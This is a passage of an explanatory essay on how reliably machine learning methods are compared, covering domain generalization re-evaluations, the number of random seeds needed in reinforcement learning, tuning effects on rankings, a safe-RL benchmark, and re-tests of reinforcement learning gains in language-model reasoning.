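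The third suspicion is that 20 trials were too few. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked this by running 100 trials on PACS. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 85.2, slightly below the 85.5 it had reached with 20 trials. It gained more than a point under each of the other two validation rules. So a larger search would probably not have helped ERM under training-domain validation, the rule that most later papers adopted. It might still have helped methods with more hyperparameters, such as DANN, which has about ten more than ERM to tune in the same 20 trials.

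A poorly chosen search range hurt results more visibly. In the 2021 results, MMD averaged only 23.4 percent on DomainNet, the largest dataset, with a standard error of 9.5 points, and came last overall under training-domain validation. Yu and colleagues found that training failed to reduce the loss with the original range for the weight of MMD's extra term. When they lowered the range tenfold, MMD matched ERM on DomainNet at 39.3 percent.

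### Methods that beat the baseline

Several later methods clearly improved on the 2021 ERM baseline without using test-domain data for selection. SWAD averages the network's weights over part of the training run, DiWA averages the weights of many separately trained networks, and MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. None needs domain labels. *ERM++* (2023), by Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, compares them with an improved version of ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets with ResNet-50.

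| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5 |
| MIRO | 65.9 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3 |
| DiWA | 68.0 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| MIRO with ERM++ | 69.4 |

SWAD has kept its advantage, ranking first on every leaderboard that Yu and colleagues compiled, 2.0 to 3.3 points ahead of ERM. The 2020 finding that domain labels add little also holds in this table, where CORAL adds 0.3 points to ERM and 0.4 to SWAD.

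ERM++ combines longer training, weight averaging, better pretrained weights and a final round of training that includes the validation data. It leads MIRO with SWAD by 0.8 points, but drops to 67.6 without the better pretrained weights and to 67.7 without the final round. The older methods could have used both, so its lead is not good evidence that ordinary training beats them. MIRO adds 1.7 points to the old baseline but only 0.5 to the new one, which is stronger evidence that much of MIRO's apparent benefit was available from better ordinary training.

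The choice of pretrained weights changed scores more than most methods did. Teterwak and colleagues tried four sets of weights for the same ResNet-50 and got average scores from 62.3 to 68.4. The set with the lowest average had higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard weights. This contradicts a conjecture by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that ImageNet accuracy largely determines how well such networks handle new domains.

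### Re-evaluations in 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, applied similar rules to models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, trying the default configuration and ten random ones for each method and dataset, with training-domain validation. They describe the gains of specialized methods over ERM as marginal. That fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6 percent and ERM 65.6, but not motor fault diagnosis, where the scores were 78.2 and 69.9. On videos of kitchen activities, the best method was about 4 to 6 points ahead of ERM, depending on the inputs. No method was best everywhere, and MBCD, which often led on the kitchen videos, came last on motor faults.

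By contrast, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no alternative training objective was significantly better than ERM overall in either of its two settings. ERM's strength therefore varies with the task, and a method's lead on one kind of data is weak evidence that it will lead on another.

Comparing methods using scores copied from earlier papers remains a problem. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still lists the 2021 ERM score of 85.5 on PACS, although ERM++ had reached 89.8. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM and a variant called IB-ERM on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The published scores are 46.1 for ERM and 56.4 for IB-ERM, but the reruns gave 49.0 and 50.3, which reduced IB-ERM's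 lead from 10.3 points to 1.3.

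## Deep reinforcement learning and the number of seeds

In *reinforcement learning*, the model usually produces its own training data, whereas the data in all of the comparisons so far existed before training began. The model controls an *agent*, such as a video game character or a simulated robot, that receives rewards for its actions. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule for choosing actions, so that the agent collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Two runs that differ only in their seed often end with very different scores, yet for years most papers compared methods using a handful of runs.

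### Why runs diverge

A simulated robot that gets a reward for moving forward starts by moving at random. If some of these movements carry it forward, training makes them more likely, and the next batch of data contains more forward motion. If the robot mostly falls over, the next batch mostly records falls, and the robot may learn to stand still. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) describe in *Let's Play Again* how unlucky starting weights or poor early actions can lead an agent to a policy that small changes don't improve, although much better policies exist.

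Scores from repeated runs can fall into clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. On one simulated task, three of five runs of *SPIRE* (2024), a method for training robot arms, ended with success rates of at least 82 percent, while the other two ended at 0 and 6 percent. A failed run had moved far from its starting policy early in training.

Averages over a few reinforcement learning runs are unstable. In the small test problem MountainCar, a run either reaches the goal and scores about −130, or fails and scores exactly −200. An algorithm produced by *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to write reinforcement learning algorithms, averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Two of the three runs failed, compared with two of the ten.

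*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) studied robots that learn from camera images and found that runs that failed completely were also an important source of variation there. One cause of these failures was an unstable network design, and rescaling the signals before the network's last layer helped considerably. Neither the starting weights nor the initial exploration caused the failures. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from particular methods, and researchers can reduce it by improving those methods.

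### The 2017 re-examination

Henderson, Islam and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They ran trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test for a difference between them gave p = 0.0016.

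This shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look more striking than others. The experiment was still a fair warning, because several papers of the time averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best few of a larger number. Such selective reporting continues in *SPIRE*, where the main results chart shows the best of five seeds and the averages are in an appendix.

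Henderson and colleagues also found that the size of the policy network affected how TRPO compared with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative that later became a common way to train language models. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two scored about the same with a small network, 2,674 for TRPO and 2,790 for PPO. With a larger network, TRPO scored 2,980 and PPO 61. PPO's policy changed far more per update with the larger network, and Henderson and colleagues suggested that PPO might need a different learning rate or limit on the size of its updates.

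Scores also depended on the implementation. Three implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Changing the task could reverse the ranking of algorithms, which from best to worst was DDPG, ACKTR, PPO and TRPO on HalfCheetah and the opposite on Hopper.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

A comparison can produce a *false positive*, which is a claimed difference between equally good methods, or a *false negative*, which is a failure to detect a real difference. A test at the 5 percent level is supposed to produce false positives in 5 percent of comparisons between equally good methods. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size.

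As an introductory example in *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran the same DDPG code under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", on HalfCheetah. With five seeds each, they found a significant difference between the two (p = 0.031).

The number of seeds needed for a given power follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each method's scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, that the methods' true averages differ by δ, and that each method gets n seeds. The variance of each average is σ²/n, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

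√(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n)

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around δ. For it to exceed the threshold 80 percent of the time, δ must lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average only 20 percent of the time. Therefore

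δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 seeds per method. Detecting half that difference takes 64, and a quarter takes 256.

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. In a pilot study with five seeds each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, a gap of 1,382, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The average of the two variances is about 1.39 million, so the formula gives 16 × 1,390,000 / 1,382², or about 12 seeds per version. Colas and colleagues arrived at 10 because they tested for a difference in only one direction, which lowers the threshold. With five seeds, their test would have missed a gap of this size 51 percent of the time. When they ran ten seeds, the gap was 1,633 and clearly significant.

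By the same formula, five seeds give 80 percent power only when the difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. In this example that is 2,100 points, or 60 percent of the weaker version's score. Many published improvements are much smaller.

Estimates of σ from a small pilot are unreliable. Colas and colleagues give an example where the right number of seeds is 17, but an unlucky pilot of five runs would suggest 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot. They also measured the false positive rate, or how often a misleading split like the one in 2017 occurs, by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups. With groups of five, one common test gave a false positive about 10 percent of the time and another slightly more than 5 percent. The scores seemed to form two clusters, which may explain part of the excess over 5 percent.

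More recent estimates are also high. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory on small grid worlds. Detecting a 10-point difference in the percentage of runs that learn the task would take 93 seeds there. A 5-point difference would take 369, about four times as many, as expected when the difference is halved. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for every combination of algorithm and task.

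### Published rankings on Atari 100k

Few groups have the compute for that many runs, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how far published results based on a few runs could be trusted. Its main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent learns each of 26 video games from 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most papers had used three or five runs per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Papers usually averaged the runs for each game and reported the median of the 26 averages.

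Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew small sets of runs from these results again and again, to see what a paper with that number of runs might have reported. The medians varied widely, and some published comparisons did not hold up:

- Published medians put OTR ahead of DER. Both are versions of an older algorithm called Rainbow. The 100 runs suggest that DER may in fact be better.
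- CURL had appeared to beat DER, but its evaluation resembled reporting the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. Evaluated in CURL's way, DER scored far above CURL's published result. The 100 runs strongly support DER as the better algorithm.
- The same kind of evaluation explained much of the reported gain of SUNRISE, another algorithm, over DER.

More seeds would not have corrected the comparison between CURL and DER, because the two papers measured different things. Reporting the best score from a run adds the same selection bias as choosing the best checkpoint on a test set in metric learning, and the bias is larger when scores fluctuate more.

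Comparing algorithms by median score also takes many runs. In a simulated comparison of an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores were 25 percent higher, the difference became statistically defensible at 25 runs per game. When the copy's scores were only 10 percent higher, it took 100 runs per game.

### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues proposed two tools that make better use of a few runs. The first, the *interquartile mean*, pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, so it drops 65 at each end and averages the middle 130.

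The ordinary mean can depend on a single game. On a longer Atari benchmark with 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond. One such score adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level would. The median has the opposite weakness, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and varies much less than the median between small sets of runs.

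The interquartile mean can hide rare failures. If an agent fails completely in a fifth of its runs on every game, those runs may all fall in the lowest quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean discards. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores and reporting the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as human performance.

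The second tool, the *stratified bootstrap*, estimates how uncertain the summary is. For each game, it draws as many runs as there are, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the new set. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results gives the confidence interval. Drawing within each game keeps every game equally represented, and pooling 26 games provides far more data than a single task. The intervals were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

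Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to other benchmarks. On six robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the developers of the UCB-DrAC algorithm had claimed an improvement, but its probability of beating another algorithm, PLR, on a randomly chosen game was only 40 to 50 percent. Such results mean that the published runs were too few to show a difference, not that the algorithms are equal.

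The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but not games, so its interval estimates how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated on the same tasks. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. In the large study of learning from recorded data, Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 25 percent of the time with ten datasets and 15 percent of the time with twenty.

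### Tuning can change the ranking too

In the first comparison on Atari 100k, the developers of an algorithm called SimPLe reported that it beat Rainbow. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts that another group then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger than SimPLe. That tuned version is DER, which later did well in the 100-run comparison.

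Algorithms have also gained more settings to tune. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters in DQN, an influential algorithm for Atari games, and 25 in Rainbow. They also measured how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each task. Their measure, *sensitivity*, is the algorithm's average score when each task gets its own best configuration, minus its average score with the best single configuration for all tasks.

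Suppose one configuration scores 1.0 on the first of two tasks and 0.2 on the second, another scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.7 on both. Tuning each task separately gives an average of 0.95, while the best shared configuration gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues tested PPO and six variants that rescale its inputs or learning signals. Many researchers believed this rescaling made PPO easier to tune. The team tried 625 configurations of each method and ran each configuration 200 times on each of five simulated robots, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. No variant both raised PPO's score and made it less sensitive to tuning. Three raised the score but also made PPO more sensitive, and for two of these the sensitivity rose by more than the score did.

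In at least one case, the ranking of plain PPO and a variant called percentile scaling reversed as the number of hyperparameters tuned separately for each robot increased. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the reversal, because each configuration was run 200 times. But the study ignored configurations that failed in more than 10 percent of runs and averaged only the successful runs of the others, so it may overstate the performance of methods that occasionally fail.

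Omi and colleagues found a similar reversal on 49 datasets. With the original code and published or closely matched settings, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL. After extensive tuning, IQL led on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. Plain imitation of the recorded behavior, which often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons, moved to the middle of the continuous-control ranking.

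Tuning doesn't always matter this much. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an example in which algorithms ranked the same whether they used one hyperparameter configuration for all tasks or a separate one for each. But the shared configuration exposed possible catastrophic failures that tuning for each task had hidden.

Seeds and tuning also interact, because selection bias is stronger when each configuration gets only one or two seeds. *RLDISCOVER* ran its winning programs again on nine tasks, and on seven of them the new score was lower than the one that had led to the program's selection. The cross-environment benchmark addresses this bias by choosing one configuration on its average over all tasks and then running it again with many more seeds. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by treating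 a fixed range for each hyperparameter as part of the method, as Teja S and colleagues do for optimizers, and then measuring how well each method does at different tuning budgets.

### Safe reinforcement learning on CRAX

In *safe reinforcement learning*, an agent must maximize its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, its *cost*, below a limit. A robot might earn reward for reaching a target and incur cost for touching hazards on the way. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of eight such tasks at three levels of difficulty and compared seven safe methods, with ordinary PPO as a reference. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. The simulation runs entirely on a graphics processor, so the full comparison took two weeks on one chip instead of nearly a year with older software. This speed made it practical to study both seeds and hyperparameters.

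They first ran 20 seeds of every method on the easiest level of each task, then measured how far the 95 percent confidence interval extended on either side of the average, as a share of that average. This half-width was about 90 percent with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and on the hardest tasks it was still about 30 percent with 20 seeds.

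Given an interval of 22 percent at five seeds, the formula for n implies that detecting a 10 percent difference between two methods would take very roughly 50 to 100 seeds, depending on how the interval was calculated. Small samples could also understate the uncertainty. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

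One of those two tasks was Point Push, in which the agent pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. In the main comparison, with ten seeds, FOCOPS earned a reward of 64.3, by far the highest of the methods that stayed under the limit. PPOLag and PPOPID, which extend PPO with a penalty that adapts to the cost, scored 26.6 and 17.2. A third extension of PPO, P3O, scored 47.7 but exceeded the limit.

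Tomilin and colleagues had taken PPO's settings from software tuned for walking robots with no cost limit. One setting, the *clip*, restricts how much the policy changes in each update. With a clip of 0.3, PPO's objective stops improving once an action becomes more than 1.3 times or less than 0.7 times as likely as before. A clip of 0.1 moves those limits to 1.1 and 0.9, so the policy changes less in each update. Tomilin and colleagues varied only the clip in a separate experiment with three seeds and shorter training.

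| Method on Point Push | Reward, clip 0.3 | Reward, clip 0.2 | Reward, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which has no clip, scored 50.3 in the same experiment. All three PPO methods therefore went from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead of it when one number changed.

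The reward rose by about 50 points for each of the three methods, and the intermediate clip gave intermediate results. Luck is very unlikely to explain this pattern, even though three seeds are few and had already been misleading on this task. For comparison, FOCOPS scored 52.8 with three seeds and 64.3 with ten at the same settings and training length, a difference of 11.5 points that is probably mostly seed noise.

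The size of the new lead is less certain. FOCOPS has its own setting that limits policy changes, and adjusting it raised the reward to 71.2 in a longer experiment. The advantage also varied by task. On the Point Goal navigation task, the three methods with a clip of 0.1 scored 37.2 to 37.4, barely above FOCOPS at 36.8.

CRAX also limits cost, counting a win only for a method whose average cost is below 25. By that rule, PPOPID and P3O would not qualify with a clip of 0.1, and PPOLag would win on Point Push. In the main results for Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of the seven safe methods, 37.2, but lost to PPOLag, at 34.3, because its cost was 25.1 instead of 24.9. With noisy scores, a difference of 0.2 in cost can easily come from the choice of seeds.

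More seeds alone would not have revealed the effect of the clip. The average of n runs estimates the expected score of one configuration, with an error that shrinks as σ/√n. Every PPOLag run in the main comparison used a clip of 0.3, so a thousand seeds would have given a very precise estimate of its performance at that setting. The confidence intervals of PPOLag and FOCOPS would have moved further apart, and the ranking would have looked more certain. The δ in the seed formula is also the difference between two configurations, and it equals the difference between two well-tuned methods only if someone has tuned both. Tomilin and colleagues found the 56-point gain for PPOLag with nine runs, three at each of three clip values.

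## Reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models' performance on mathematics and coding problems. The language model is the policy, and each token it writes is an action. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Papers that introduce RLVR methods often report large gains on small sets of contest problems. Researchers who re-tested these methods in 2025 and 2026 found that many of the gains shrank or vanished when they prompted every model properly, sampled enough answers, and parsed all the answers in the same way.

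### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The usual baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it, as Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, explain. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

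A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an *advantage* A_i of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, and PPO-style clipping limits the change. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

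### Noise in a 30-question test

Many RLVR papers report scores on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest with 30 questions. If a model answers each question once and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points.

Part of this error comes from the choice of questions and part from the randomness of the model's answers. Let p be the probability that the model gets a particular question right. With N questions and k answers to each, the variance of the score is

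Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(Nk)

where E is the average over questions. Suppose p is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half. With one answer per question, the choice of questions contributes an error of 7.3 points and answer sampling contributes 5.5, which combine to 9.1. With 32 answers per question, the sampling error falls to 1 point, but the total is still 7.4. Two models that take the same test share much of the error from the choice of questions, so it matters less for the difference between them.

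Training seeds add a third kind of noise, because training the model again would change p itself. Sampling more answers gives a more precise score for one trained model, but it doesn't reduce this noise either. Measuring how much the method's results vary requires more training runs.

### Re-testing the released models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores depend on how models are evaluated. They tested released models, so their random seeds affect only how answers are sampled. The first experiments covered nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Two were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its larger model R1. Five were versions of the smaller R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning, and the other two were also trained on R1's reasoning.

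Across 20 seeds, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. Hochlehnert and colleagues report these as standard deviations, but the figures are probably ranges, since independent sampling on 30 questions cannot give a standard deviation much above 9 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

Evaluation settings affected scores about as much as random seeds did. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Low limits on answer length cut off long solutions and lowered scores. Models did best with a mathematics prompt in the chat format they were trained on, and omitting that format hurt instruction-tuned models most.

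The same model also scored up to 8 points differently on AIME 2024 when run on different computer clusters. Some of this difference is probably sampling noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Switching evaluation software left one model's score unchanged and lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7, but with only three seeds this is weak evidence of a software effect.

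Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested a larger set of models on six benchmarks, using the same hardware and software for all of them and settings suited to each. Tu, Wu and colleagues later ran some of the same models, generating 32 answers per question, in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). The table shows accuracy in percent for the smaller R1-Distill and three models trained from it.

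| Model | AIME 2024, original report | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | – | 28.7 | – | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 |

Open-RS3's gain almost disappeared, but DeepScaleR kept a lead of about 8 points over R1-Distill in both years' contests. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only one of these R1-Distill successors with robust gains across benchmarks.

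They found no significant improvement for STILL-3, but this is less clear from their own numbers. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors if answer sampling is the only source of noise. The paper's opening chart compares such gains with the spread of single R1-Distill runs, which is a stricter standard than the uncertainty of a ten-run average. Still, the lead was only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, and Tu and colleagues measured a lower score for STILL-3 on AIME 2024.

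The re-tests did not lower every score. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6 percent for DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, above the 50.0 percent its developers had reported. They also warn that some original reports used different metrics, so a difference between two scores does not necessarily indicate an error.

Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model without reasoning training. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 percent and three models trained from it with reinforcement learning scored 76.5 to 79.4, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. One of the three, LIMR, gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost about 1 on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the main exception, as its 7-billion-parameter version beat the corresponding instruction-tuned model on five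 of the six benchmarks. The paper's text incorrectly states that it did so on all six.

The paper also concludes that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, generalizes better than reinforcement learning. But many of those solutions came from larger models, so the fine-tuned models had a source of knowledge that RLVR does not use.

### Understated baselines

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RLVR with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to 70.8. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, while rewarding any answer placed in the box that marks a final answer, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

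Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that the starting score was too low. They compared the baselines in seven popular papers with official or standardized results. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3 percent, higher than the 63.2 percent it reached after training with the format reward. In several of the seven papers, the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated starting model. Better prompts and sampling settings could therefore have produced the same improvement without training.

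A reader of the essay's forum version pointed out that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be best to re-test both models, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained ones. So nobody can correct the gain from random rewards by subtracting 64.3 from 70.8. The essay shows that the evidence for the gains was weak, but it doesn't show that the gains were false.

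In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team reported that its training results held across several prompts. But it found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That is nearly as much as training with random rewards raised it, so a gain of this size over the default prompt is poor evidence of new ability.

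The original paper offers a partial explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 percent. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90 percent. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a share of 90 percent would give a score of 57.6, and a share of 100 percent would give 60.9. The shift toward code can explain roughly 8 to 12 points of the 21.4-point gain, and less if the model tended to use code on easier questions.

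According to the 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues, random rewards can cause such a shift because GRPO's clip favors behavior that is already common. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO drifted toward the action the starting model preferred but the simpler algorithm REINFORCE did not. Spurious rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and Shao and colleagues state in their revised abstract that the gains on Qwen do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

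*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) attributes much of its gain to better formatting. Up to about 20 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 fell into repetition, compared with 2 percent of a small Llama model's. Training on one example still did better than a format reward or showing the model solved examples, so formatting did not explain the whole gain.

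Some Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it got the final answer right for 58 percent of them. On the newer AIME 2025, it got none right. AIME is also much harder, which may explain some of that gap, but it doesn't explain why a Llama model got only 2.8 percent right on MATH-500.

### Reading the same answer in two places

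*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) avoids the gap in the 2025 critique by re-scoring stored answers from both models. It covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a starting model and its RLVR-trained version. Scoring programs often look for the final answer in a box. On one science question, both models in a pair chose B, but the starting model wrote its choice in a sentence and the trained model put it in a box. A program that read only boxes therefore marked only the trained model's answer correct.

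On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, public scoring programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points, while Lyu's program, which accepted clearly stated answers in either form, found 4.0. These averages cover only the comparisons with a clear reported gain in which Lyu's program could read enough of both models' answers. In those comparisons, 82 percent of the reported gain came from the change in format, or 77 percent when other language models read the answers instead. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the 82 percent to 75. A 32-billion-parameter pair of models trained with another recipe showed almost no such effect.

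The effect was also close to zero on free-form mathematics, where both models already boxed nearly all of the answers that Lyu's program could read. Misread answers are therefore unlikely to explain these models' gains in mathematics, though repetition that keeps a model from answering could still lower its baseline score.

### Training seeds and GRPO baselines in 2026

Training adds noise that more careful scoring does not remove. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the same 1,000 questions. The model always output its most likely next token, so the spread came from training alone.

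From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They used the same kind of seed formula as in robot control, with 90 percent power. Both numbers were beyond their budget. The estimates are very uncertain because three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, which would put the seeds needed per arm for the 6.3-point effect anywhere from 3 to about 400. The runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the figures may not carry over to RLVR.

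One training method can beat another in every run, but by very different margins. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, with their new method, MCPO, which gives more credit to tokens where the model gave two candidates similar probabilities. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each method on five different samples of training problems and scored 32 answers per test question. On AIME 2024, MCPO led by 8.9, 10.6, 11.2, 12.6 and 17.4 points. Averaged over six benchmarks, its lead ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 points, with a mean of 6.6.

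Answer sampling explains at most about a third of the variance between the five AIME gains. The rest comes from differences between training runs, possibly because some GRPO baselines were weak. The two largest gains occurred in runs where GRPO had learned to write very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens against a training limit of 10,240. Liu and colleagues tuned neither method and acknowledge that a stronger GRPO baseline might narrow the gap. The five seeds changed only the training problems, so they may understate how much results vary.

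Jayadas and colleagues were more careful with the baseline. Before training a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, they improved its prompt, which raised the untrained model's score first 6.6-fold and then by a further factor of about 1.7. Training still raised the score from 9.2 to 35.2 percent in the best run. They also compared three rewards with three seeds each, and models trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest every time, including on exact matches.

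If the three rewards were equally good, the same one would come last in all three seeds with probability 1/9, so this result is suggestive at most. A possible reason for it is that a strict reward leaves many groups without a single success. If 5 percent of answers succeed, a group of five has no successes 77 percent of the time, while a group of sixteen has none 44 percent of the time. The ranking might therefore change with a larger group, which the study did not test. Jayadas and colleagues also used the test data to choose checkpoints, though they did so for all three rewards.

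### Training compute

The ranking can also depend on when training stops. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Shao and colleagues saw gains from most rewards within 50 steps, but from random rewards only after about 100. A comparison at step 50 would exaggerate the final difference between random rewards and the others. Jayadas and colleagues stopped their main comparison at step 180 for every run, because choosing the best checkpoint from the whole run favors longer runs.

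Training two methods for the same number of steps does not guarantee that they use the same compute. Liu and colleagues trained both MCPO and GRPO for 200 steps, but on the test questions MCPO's answers averaged 3,275 tokens and GRPO's 1,208. If the answers during training differed in the same way, MCPO used far more compute per step. Liu and colleagues did not measure total tokens or training time, so their results cannot show whether GRPO would catch up with MCPO if given the same compute.

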